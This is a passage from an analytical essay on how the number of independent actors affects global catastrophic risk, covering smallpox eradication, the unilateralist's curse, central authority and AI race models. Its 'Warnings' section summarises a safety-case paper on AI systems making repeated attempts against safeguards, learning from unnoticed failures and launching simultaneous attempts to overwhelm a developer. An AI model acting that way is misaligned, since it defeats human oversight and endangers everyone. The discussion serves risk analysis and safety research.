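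In their earlier paper, Kunreuther and Heal suggest other ways to start the process. A fine of just over 22 on every insecure member would make all ten invest, so nobody would have to pay it, whereas somebody always has to pay for a subsidy. An archipelago without a central authority has nobody to levy the fine, but its members could form an association and refuse to deal with outsiders that neglect their safety. Kunreuther and Heal suggest the International Air Transport Association could have done this with airlines that didn't screen bags.

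A member whose costs are above pL would not invest even if everyone else were secure, so tipping cannot bring it in. One such member may be enough to cause a global harm.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated. Eradication is a weakest-link problem because a disease disappears from the world only if every country gets rid of it. A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* contrasts this with climate change, which the rest of the world can address without Monaco's help.

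Barrett himself warns that eradication is not always in every country's interest. *Eradication versus control* explains that countries sometimes need only an assurance that all the others will eliminate the disease, but in other cases the last country has no reason to eliminate it even with that assurance. *Global Disease Eradication* shows that this can happen even if the world as a whole would gain, because the last country considers only its own benefit, and its neighbours' vaccinations have already made infection less likely.

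The history of smallpox mostly fits the easier case. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to eradicate the disease in 1959 but provided little money. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, describes how India began its own campaign a month later and failed, largely for administrative reasons. India had good reason to succeed, since one estimate put the benefit to the country at $150 million a year and the cost at $17 million, but it lacked an effective strategy and the organisation to carry one out.

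In 1967 WHO launched an intensified campaign against smallpox with a budget of $2.4 million a year. Doctors found the last naturally occurring case in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Miller and colleagues give these totals, in US dollars.

| Cost or benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spent by international donors | $98 million |
| Spent by countries where smallpox was still present | $200 million |
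| Benefit to developing countries | $1,070 million a year |
| Benefit to industrial countries | $350 million a year |

The United States had already eliminated smallpox but still vaccinated its people in case travellers brought it back. Eradication saved the country about $150 million a year. Barrett calculates that if the United States had paid the entire international share of the cost, it would have got back 50 times what it spent. Like the port that would pay the village even if the town gave nothing, it had reason to pay alone.

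No country paid the entire share. During the first seven years, donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) suggests that the United States hoped others would contribute, and that nobody there lobbied for the savings because they were spread so thinly across the population. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* concludes that success was not inevitable, although in theory free-riding should not have been a problem.

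Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. Miller and colleagues point out that the vaccine withstood heat and worked after one dose, everyone infected developed a recognisable rash, and the disease spread slowly. Other precautions may be much harder to supply from outside or to check.

Not every poor country wanted eradication as much as India did. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem for Ethiopia than the mild form of smallpox that circulated there. Outside money helps in that situation too, because Ethiopia did not object to eliminating the disease but had more urgent uses for its resources.

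### Communities that want the dangerous act

Money helps much less when a community believes the precaution itself is harmful. In 2004, local leaders in Kano state, in northern Nigeria, refused to join a polio vaccination drive because they believed the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special campaigns in areas with more than 300 million people. Miller and colleagues report that WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin.

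All the hopeful results depend on every community wanting at least some protection. If one community would choose to build no wall, the only equilibrium in Cornes and Hartley's model is no protection, and only payment can raise the wall. Payment works if the community would accept less than the others would gain. But a community that sincerely thinks a dangerous act would benefit the world may regard the money as a bribe to do wrong, and the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not accept any amount. Tipping doesn't work on them either, because it makes safety more valuable only to people who already want it.

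Countries eradicated smallpox because all of them were better off without it. But Miller and colleagues note that some governments have since stockpiled vaccine in case terrorists release the virus, and that scientists can now build viruses from published genomes, so even a virus that no longer existed anywhere might return.

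## The case for keeping many independent decision-makers

If a community sincerely wants to do something dangerous and refuses payment to stop, others can prevent it only if somebody has the power to overrule it. Defenders of independent decision-making think such a power, or even a strong custom of deferring to others, would do more harm than it prevented. Some point to what dissenters have achieved, and others to the danger of giving one body so much control. The usual reply is that people can recover from most mistakes independent actors make but not from a global catastrophe, which answers some of these arguments well and others poorly.

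### What dissenters have achieved

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, concede that it is not clear from history that the world would have been better off had everyone followed it. Dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, even though most of their contemporaries were hostile and institutions tried to stop them. The 2013 working paper gives the example of Galileo, who promoted the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped, which the paper calls embarrassing. The 2016 version leaves out Galileo but keeps the concession.

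Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the record of dissent may look better than it was because people remember the dissenters who succeeded. Even if successes were rarer than failures, dissent may have done more good than harm, because the successes may have been more extreme. If nine failures each do 1 unit of harm and one success does 20 units of good, the world is 11 units better off. Some evidence is also missing. A discovery leaves no trace if its author deferred to colleagues and never published it, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

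They also argue that the curse could be real and worth lifting even if it has done more good than harm so far. It may have done good by offsetting other forces that held people back. For example, if scholars in the past deferred far too much to authority, the curse would have partly cancelled out that error.

The earlier model of four communities shows how this could happen. The communities gain an average of 0.33 per proposal with their best threshold of 1, compared with 0.23 if they are naive. Suppose fear of punishment has raised everyone's threshold to 1 before anyone has heard of the curse. If the communities then learn about the curse and raise their thresholds to 2, they miss so many good acts that the average gain falls back to 0.23. Bostrom and colleagues compare this kind of partial fix to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

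This explanation fits Galileo, whom the Church put on trial, but not Thomas Austin, since nobody punished settlers for importing rabbits. What people should do now depends on how much of the old pressure remains. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours for being original and for being first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees and lists forces that still hold people back, including loyalty to one's group, the reflexive conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch found in his experiments, and punishments that range from execution to a refusal of funding. Neither side measures these forces, and they must differ a great deal between activities, since a scientist who publishes first may win a prize while an official who leaks a secret may go to prison.

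The other explanation, which appears only in the 2013 paper, is that the dissenters were lucky, just as a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. One objection is that luck is unlikely to explain many successes. If dissenters' ventures were independent and each had a 40 per cent chance of turning out well, the chance that more than half of 100 ventures did so would be below 2 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the outcomes may have been correlated, so that many people were in effect placing a single bet on the benefits of science and innovation. Winning a single bet with a 40 per cent chance of success would not be surprising.

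It is hard to rule out that the bet on independent decision-makers succeeded by luck, because there is only one history to examine, but one success is still evidence about the odds. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the bet had an 80 per cent chance and a 40 per cent chance of success should, after one success, think the 80 per cent figure twice as likely as the other. Some of the ventures were also independent of each other, since the end of slavery did not depend on whether Galileo was right. The outcome of the bet on technology is still unknown, and if science one day produces an invention that destroys civilisation, people will lose the earlier gains too.

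If past dissenters were lucky, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. But if those dissenters were making up for too much deference, adopting the principle could do harm wherever people still defer too much.

### Heroes and inventions

The LessWrong post adds four heroes to the list:

- Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm;
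- Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis;
- Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors disinfect their hands before attending births;
- Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom.

These cases give less support to acting alone on global risks than they seem to. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who were not seeking the good of all, whereas the unilateralist's curse arises from honest disagreement about what that good requires. Semmelweis could try his method in one hospital and stop if it failed. Petrov helped prevent a global harm by declining to treat an alarm as real, which is a good reason to let many people block a catastrophic act but not to let many people start one.

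According to the post, the benefits of independent action far exceed the costs in most areas, and a general rule of deference would be another obstacle to progress. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but claims that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". Rotblat's disclosure and the hydrogen bomb article are strong evidence against the claim about altruists.

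One reader replied that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't". If the inventor of the machine gun had kept quiet, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, so his decision mattered little, but an invention that could end civilisation would be different. Others objected that people in every age could have said the same of their own inventions, and that such innovations have not led to very bad outcomes for humanity in general. Another reader listed technologies whose effects have become more global and harder to reverse, such as fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and microplastics.

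Gunpowder could not have killed everybody, however badly people used it, so surviving gunpowder is little evidence that people would survive an engineered pathogen. The historical argument for keeping many independent decision-makers is therefore strong for acts whose damage others can contain or repair, but weak for acts that could cause a global catastrophe. It is hard to tell the two kinds of act apart in time. In 1939, uranium experiments seemed to be ordinary physics until Rotblat and a few others realized that they could lead to a bomb.

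Another reader questioned what it means to act alone. Suppose 90 of 100 communities take their view of some act from the same guru, while the other ten, which follow different religions and advisers, all conclude that he is wrong. Acting on the ten communities' view would look unilateral, although the 90 supply only one independent judgement. If the guru and each of the ten are right 75 per cent of the time, and there is no other evidence, the odds are almost 20,000 to one that the guru is wrong.

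That reader advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the earlier slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The added worry is that people who want to prevent unilateral action will also discourage unorthodox opinions. The group would then lose the independent judgements that make its collective decisions reliable.

### Who gains when people defer

Some groups do harm, and everyone else benefits if any single member can break them up. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. If there are ten bosses and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the cartel has a 60 per cent chance of lasting the year. If the bosses learn to defer to one another, and each one's chance of leaving falls to 1 per cent, the cartel's chance of survival rises to 90 per cent. A large conspiracy is fragile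 for the same reason that a world of many communities looks dangerous, which is that the chance of at least one member acting, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises with the number of members.

The principle of conformity applies only to people acting for the common good, so it does not cover groups like the mafia. A broader worry is that better coordination helps groups that are already powerful get what they want. If the richest countries learned to defer to one another about cooling the planet, they might also find it easier to agree on terms that benefited only themselves.

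Daniel Ellsberg had security clearance to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and he leaked them to the press. Most others with clearance presumably thought that a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those able to leak the papers and followed the result, he would probably have kept quiet.

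Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might avoid this result, since many outsiders might have voted for release. But the outsiders had not read the papers, so Ellsberg would have had to guess their votes. Anyone who wants to act alone can imagine an electorate that agrees with him. A vote limited to those able to act can also be biased in either direction. Communities that thought a technology harmful may never have developed it, so a vote among those that have it will tend to favour using it. Officials with access to the papers were biased against release. One reply to the LessWrong post points out that most of those who chose not to leak had taken part in what the papers revealed.

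If Ellsberg had been wrong, the damage would have been serious but limited, mostly to American policy and its war. The same leniency should not extend to a scientist who wants to publish the design of a pathogen. But some whistle-blowers help prevent catastrophes. If a community secretly runs a careless laboratory, the rest of the world may learn of it only if a member defies his colleagues. A custom of deference that silenced such people could reduce well-meant mistakes, which e measures, but raise p, which includes accidents.

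### A single point of failure

Engineers try to design systems without a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system. A body strong enough to stop every community from causing a catastrophe would be such a part. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that people who study human extinction neglect "response risk", the danger created by measures meant to reduce another danger.

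Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is the history of emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and it broadly underpins the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp also link the end of the Roman Republic and the rise of the Nazis to emergency powers that became normal. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for each disaster's severity.

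Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for how a government responds to a threat of this size. The United States gave the President alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. The government also built an unprecedented system of military secrecy, though Cremer and Kemp doubt that it did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

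These cases show that emergency measures can be dangerous, but not how often they are. Cremer and Kemp chose examples that ended badly, and other governments have given up their emergency powers when a crisis passed. Their criticism of the surveillance Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world hypothesis is more specific. They report little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as powerful states and very large technology companies, often run the surveillance.

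A formula helps to compare this danger with the danger from independent communities. Let g be the chance that the central body causes a disaster for everyone in a given period, either by mistake or by becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. Suppose first that it prevents every disaster the communities would have caused. The world is then safer with the body if

g < 1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is the same as

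N > ln(1 − g) / ln(1 − p).

For small risks, this is roughly g divided by p. The table gives the smallest number of communities at which the central body is safer. With fewer, independence is safer.

| Chance that the central body fails in a century (g) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 52 | 513 |
| 20% | 23 | 224 | 2,232 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 | 6,932 |

If each of 200 independent communities has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in a century, their combined risk is 18 per cent. A central body would be safer if the risk under it were 5 per cent, but not if it were 20 per cent. The comparison also depends on how many people or states could cause the disaster. Sotos put that number at about two for nuclear weapons. If each of the two had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, placing both arsenals under one authority would make sense only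 if the risk under that authority were below 2 per cent. If thousands of laboratories could each cause a pandemic, even a rather dangerous authority might be the safer choice.

Few real bodies would prevent every disaster. If a central body lowers each community's risk from p to p′, it is safer only if

N > ln(1 − g) / (ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p′)).

With a 1 per cent chance that each community causes the catastrophe (p) and a 20 per cent chance that the body becomes a tyranny (g), the break-even number of communities is 23 if the body prevents every catastrophe. It rises to 45 if the body halves each community's risk, and to 222 if it cuts that risk by only a tenth. The result also depends on how bad a tyranny would be. If people regard it as half as bad as the catastrophe, a body that prevents every catastrophe becomes preferable at 11 communities instead of 23.

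These values are illustrations. No world authority of this kind has existed, so nobody can estimate g from experience, and Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers for such uncertain risks give a false sense of precision. The value of g would also vary. A body that had to watch more communities, or more kinds of activity, would need more power and might be more dangerous. Democratic control might make it safer. Cremer and Kemp argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

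Some writers want the public to deliberate about which risks to take, and think bans on dangerous technologies deserve more attention than surveillance. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. But if one community could use a banned technology alone, someone would still have to enforce the ban against communities that refuse to sign.

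A tyranny in one country may fall because foreigners defeat it, shelter its opponents or show its people that others live better. If a central body created to prevent a global catastrophe became a worldwide tyranny, there would be no foreigners to do these things. Creating that body could therefore be a mistake as irreversible as the catastrophe itself, so the choice depends on how likely and how bad each one is.

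A narrower body might reduce both dangers. *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an argument about AI companies by the writer Alex Chalmers. He thinks decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors, set limits and step in when things go wrong, and he wants explicit constitutional limits. His proposal is close to the modest centres that Nozick and Alexander describe. Such a body would probably lower g, but with fewer powers it would also prevent fewer disasters, so p′ would be higher.

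### What communities learn from experiments

In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues for experiment much as Nozick does, with examples from recent projects. He wants "tribes" to experiment with culture and "zones", small areas with some legal autonomy inside existing countries, to experiment with rules.

One rule he would like to see tested is compulsory insurance in place of much regulation. People could do what they liked as long as an insurer with enough capital agreed to pay for any harm. Próspera, a zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, is trying this, but so far the zone itself runs the only insurer.

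Buterin argues that small, voluntary experiments also limit the damage that ambitious people can do. The founder of a zone has to persuade people to move there and soon finds out whether his ideas work, whereas someone who takes over a government can impose the same ideas on a whole country without testing them. Buterin says that people who start working on tribes and zones become visibly less interested in taking over countries, though he offers only his own experience as evidence.

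Vitalik Buterin's experience shows how hard it is to keep communities different. In 2023 he brought about 200 people together for two months in Zuzalu, a temporary town in Montenegro. It inspired many similar projects, but he found that they tended to become shorter, smaller and more generic. They often stopped trying new forms of government and seeking legal autonomy.

If communities can copy whatever works best elsewhere, learning follows the best-shot rule. Suppose the quality of communities' institutions follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next table compares the average quality of the best community with the risk of a global disaster.

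| Communities (N) | Average quality of the best one | Chance of a global disaster in a century if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |

Many independent communities can try different experiments, see how each one turned out, and copy the best. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, the community with the highest estimate of an action's value acts before anyone knows the result. The benefit grows slowly as communities are added, however. Going from 100 communities to 1,000 improves the best result by only 0.7 standard deviations, while the risk of a catastrophe rises more than sixfold.

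A community that tries a new housing law or a new kind of school cannot destroy the others, so more communities running such experiments means more learning without global danger. For these experiments, the reply about recoverable mistakes supports most of what Buterin wants. It counts against him only on activities that can cause harm worldwide. No insurer could pay for that harm, and keeping the experiment small gives no protection, because 100 people could release a pathogen as easily as a whole country could.

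Buterin counts recklessly building superintelligent AI among the dangers of large-scale business and politics. He expects the global centres of power to reach superintelligence long before everyone else, so small communities would at first add little to that danger. But he thinks anyone will eventually be able to build it, and the number of communities would then affect the risk.

Variety may be valuable even if somebody finds an excellent way to live. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) applies Nozick's idea to a future with very advanced AI. He argues that if a single good utopia took over the world, people would lose other good ways of life, including some based on values that nobody holds yet. With no other cultures to learn from, they might never discover what they had lost, so this mistake could also be permanent.

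Ramsahoye worries just as much about communities that protect their variety by sealing themselves off. If every community closed its borders and filtered all outside information, people could not leave bad communities and good ideas could not spread, so harmful societies would last as long as decent ones. Communities can learn from each other only if people and ideas can cross their borders, but infections can then spread between them too.

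## Whether the risks are independent and reach everyone

Trade and travel spread infections between communities, but they also spread the same textbooks, suppliers and habits of thought, so communities can make the same mistake at the same time. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N leaves this out because it assumes that the communities' risks are independent. It also assumes that every disaster reaches everyone. Dropping either assumption can change the result a great deal. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the examples use invented numbers, except where a named source supplies them, to show whether each effect raises or lowers the risk.

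### Shared mistakes

If ten communities judge a harmful act independently, and each has a 15.9 per cent chance (e) of wrongly thinking it good, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Suppose instead that half the time all ten hold the same view, perhaps because they rely on the same study, and the other half they judge independently. When they share a view they act like one community, and the chance is 15.9 per cent. The overall chance is the average of the two, 49 per cent. With a hundred communities it is 58 per cent, and adding more raises it no further.

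That ceiling depends on the communities agreeing completely half the time. It may be more realistic to suppose that they always agree in part. In the last column, each community's error has two parts of equal typical size, one from a flaw in evidence that they all use and one from its own misjudgement. With e still at 15.9 per cent, the ceiling disappears.

| Communities (N) | Independent errors | Same view half the time | Half of every error shared |
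|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 49% | 54% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 58% | 96% |

As long as each community adds some error of its own, a large enough group will include one whose own optimism outweighs the shared evidence for caution. Communities that all follow one adviser are closer to the middle pattern, while governments that read the same scientific papers and then draw their own conclusions are closer to the last.

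Accidents can also have shared causes. Suppose each of 100 communities has a probability p of about 1 per cent per century of triggering a global catastrophe, but half of that risk comes from equipment that one firm supplies to all of them and that fails either everywhere or nowhere. The chance of at least one trigger is then about 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the risks were independent. The expected number of triggers is the same in both cases, but a shared failure causes 100 at once, and one is enough for a global catastrophe.

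However, agreement also makes communities more likely to miss a beneficial act. Under the middle pattern, ten communities would miss an act whose V is +1 about 8 per cent of the time, whereas ten independent ones would almost never miss it. Agreement also conflicts with the reason for having many communities. Nozick and Buterin want them to differ because a copy of an existing community teaches nobody anything. But this variety makes their errors more independent, so one of them is more likely to do something the others rightly think dangerous.

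### Dangers that may not be possible

Communities share something more basic than opinions, which is the laws of physics. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some disaster is physically possible and that, if it is, each community has a p of 1 per cent per century. The total risk is

0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.01)^N].

The chance of a catastrophe is 6.3 per cent with 100 communities and 10 per cent with 1,000. It cannot exceed 10 per cent however many communities there are, because that is the chance that physics allows the disaster at all. Each community's overall chance of causing the disaster is 0.1 per cent, but putting that figure into the basic formula gives 63 per cent for 1,000 communities, which is wrong because it treats one unanswered question about physics as 1,000 separate ones.

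The ceiling applies to Stone's argument about settling the galaxy. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the near-certainty of disaster depends on the assumption that some harm could destroy a galactic civilisation. If the chance that such a harm exists is 20 to 70 per cent, as he estimated in 2026, then even hundreds of millions of star systems cannot raise the total risk above that chance. The risk would still be enormous, but disaster would not be almost inevitable.

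Stone's guesses from 2025 imply a much higher ceiling. For each of ten dangers, he estimated the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody set it off. For strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, he put the first chance at 20 per cent and the second at 80. His figures are 100 and 80 for artificial superintelligence, and 75 and 90 for conflict with aliens. Stone concludes that the list is extremely likely to contain a real threat. If the ten are independent, the chance from his numbers is 99.6 per cent.

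The risks are not independent. Self-replicating machines, superintelligence and hostile aliens would all be much less dangerous if defenders in space had the advantage over attackers. They may have it, because a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit from light years away. If all three threats failed for that reason, the chance that at least one of the other seven is real would be 74 per cent. Excluding vacuum decay as well would lower it to 48 per cent. That figure comes from strange matter and a set of 10 per cent guesses about subjects that nobody understands, such as time travel and collisions between universes. Combining these small guesses produces a large number but doesn't add any knowledge about the subjects.

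Uncertainty about physics also means that the risk should fall with each century that passes safely. In the earlier example, if 100 communities get through a century without triggering the disaster, the chance that it is possible falls from 10 per cent to 3.9 per cent, because a possible disaster would probably have happened by then. The risk for the next century is then 2.5 per cent instead of 6.3. This holds only if people can treat their own survival as evidence, which is open to question because nobody would survive a complete catastrophe to observe it.

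Research could settle some of these questions for every community. Stone expects particle physicists to find out eventually whether vacuum decay is possible. A negative answer would rule out the risk however many communities there are, whereas care by one community cannot rule out the risk from the others.

### Communities, people and permission

N is the number of communities, but a person or a laboratory carries out the dangerous act. If people act without regard to any authority, borders make little difference to the risk. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a one in 800 billion chance of causing a global disaster in a century. The total chance is about 1 per cent whether they live in one community or a thousand.

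If scientists need permission and obey the law, the number of separate authorities greatly affects the risk. Suppose a hundred scientists want to do the same experiment, whose V is −1, and all obey the law. Under one world authority, the experiment takes place only if that authority misjudges it, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. If ten authorities each decide for their own scientists, the chance that at least one allows it is 82 per cent. The number of scientists has no effect, as long as each authority has at least one who asks permission.

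The right to leave a community, which Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander all protect, is meant to let people escape rules they find oppressive. It also lets a scientist whose community has refused her project apply to another, so a single scientist can have ten chances at approval if there are ten communities. If a danger depends on permission, the relevant N is therefore the number of authorities willing to hear a request. If it comes from people who don't seek permission, N is the number of people with the means and the will to act.

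Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or from a handful of powerful actors. In their model, an attacker who intends to cause a biological event has to complete a series of steps to do so. Powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them, so which group matters more depends on how hard the act is.

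The main result of *Who Should We Fear More* is that whoever caused such an event would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are much more numerous. If causing one took fewer steps, weak actors would quickly become the more likely source. A simplified version shows why. Suppose ten states and 100,000 individuals all attempt an attack. Each state has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, and each individual a 10 per cent chance.

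| Necessary steps | Expected successes by states | Expected successes by individuals | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 100 | 93% |

Each extra step cuts the individuals' successes by nine tenths and the states' by only one tenth, so the individuals' greater numbers make up for their lower chance of success only when few steps are needed.

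By the same reasoning, breaking up a country can lower the risk while a weapon is hard to build and raise it once building one becomes easy, if the parts are weaker than the whole. Suppose a large state has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, and would divide into ten small states that each have a 60 per cent chance. If the weapon takes eight steps, the large state has a 43 per cent chance of success, while the chance that at least one of the ten small states succeeds, each trying separately, is only 16 per cent. If it takes four steps, the chances are 66 per cent for the large state and 75 per cent for at least one of the small ones.

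People disagree about how near biology is to that point. According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an online essay, bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because of technical limits. The essay attributes most of the future risk to the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. It therefore favours measures that keep those means from poorly resourced attackers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

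Screening adds a step to the chain. In the table, going from four steps to five cuts the individuals' expected successes from ten to one. But if one community's suppliers do not screen and will ship anywhere, an attacker can order from them, and the chain is back to four steps. The protection from screening therefore depends on the laxest community, as the island's dyke depends on its lowest section.

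### Warnings

The analysis so far assumes that nobody hears about anyone else's attempts. In practice, a failed attack or a contained laboratory leak may lead people elsewhere to take more care. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects the total risk in *Safety Cases*, a paper on how a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) could show that the systems it runs are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They call 1 − (1 − p)^N a naive model, partly because the developer may notice a failed attempt and respond to it.

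They consider an extreme response, in which the developer shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that somebody catches it. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − s − c, and the next attempt follows. The chance that an attempt eventually succeeds is

s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + …,

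which adds up to

s / (s + c).

If an attempt succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time and somebody catches it 0.9 per cent of the time, the limit is 10 per cent. The table compares this with the naive formula.

| Attempts | Nobody reacts | Everybody stops after the first capture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |

The limit depends on the ratio of captures to successes. Making every attempt less likely to succeed and less likely to come to light, by the same factor, would postpone the disaster without making it less likely in the end. Better detection lowers the limit. If nothing comes to light before the first success, c is zero and the limit is 100 per cent. Bostrom's surprising strangelets, where nobody suspects the danger, could be such a case.

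Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent. An AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards, which makes its next attempt more likely to succeed. They suggest allowing for this by giving systems several practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. Human attackers also learn from unnoticed failures.

The risk also depends on timing. Clymer and colleagues warn that systems acting together could make so many attempts at once that they overwhelm a developer before it has time to respond. With the figures above, if attempts came in waves of 100 and people could react only between waves, the limit would rise from 10 per cent to 15. If all 1,000 came together, the limit would be 63 per cent, the same as if nobody could react. Communities that adopt a new technology within the same few years are closer to this second case than those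 that adopt it one after another.

The larger difficulty for a plural world is that autonomous communities each decide for themselves whether to stop, whereas a developer can switch off all its own systems. If nine communities in ten give up after the first capture and the rest carry on, the risk over 1,000 intended attempts is about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they all stop. The communities that carry on would be those least impressed by the warning.

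### Rivals

Some communities may understand a warning and still carry on because they are afraid of falling behind. In that case, each community's p depends on how many rivals it has, so p is not fixed.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model also fits other technological races where the winner gains a large advantage. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, where 1 is completely safe. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner took precautions of 0.7, its project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

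Only the winning team can cause the disaster, so adding a team changes the risk only by changing how careful the winner is. The table uses the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 4 and moderate hostility between teams, meaning that a rival's safe victory is half as bad for a team as a disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
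|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| 20 | 60% | 64% | 64% |

Risk generally rises with the number of teams, but in the middle column it falls slightly from two teams to five before rising at ten. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win among five teams than between two. With ten teams, the greater pressure to cut corners outweighs this effect.

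The table also shows a limit to the advice that communities should share what they know. Sharing evidence about whether an act is harmful weakens the unilateralist's curse, but sharing information about who is ahead makes this race more dangerous at every size shown, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

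One might expect rivals to slow down if the disaster were bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains an argument that they would not. Suppose two developers are ready to deploy a system that has an 80 per cent chance of working safely. Deploying costs 10, a safe system is worth 30 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other, and a disaster costs each of them D. A developer that deploys can expect

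0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × D − 10.

If its rival deploys instead, it can expect

−0.2 × D.

The difference is 14, and D cancels out. If D is 100, deploying has an expected value of −6 and letting the rival deploy has one of −20, so each developer rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. Raising D to 1,000 does not change the choice. The paper concludes that smaller disasters, which it calls "warning shots", would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would still be there.

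Sharing the prize could stop both developers from hurrying, but someone would have to make the winner share it. If the loser received 30 per cent, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 14 to −0.4.

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one developer holds back, the other goes ahead. The comparison leaves out the case where neither deploys, which both would prefer and which is worth 0 to each. The paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of being first. On this account, the best time for rivals to agree to hold back is before any of them is close to deploying.

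Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find a case for restraint. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A state that races is more likely to win, but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds, which would be a catastrophe for both. They chose this figure based on surveys in which experts differ widely. Unlike in the case of the two developers above, pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe, because the state that pauses may still win, and would then do so safely.

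Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and small advantages count for a lot. By the paper's formulas, both states race if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does best by matching the other, so a joint pause can last if they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races. If the states are less sure which of them would win, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

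Human extinction might well be more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But a government acts on its own estimate of the harm, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may race whatever the true figure is. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Based on work by Armstrong and colleagues, they expect that adding more states would leave fewer situations in which pausing is rational. If so, p rises with N, and the basic formula, which holds p constant, understates the danger of having many rivals.

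### How far disasters spread

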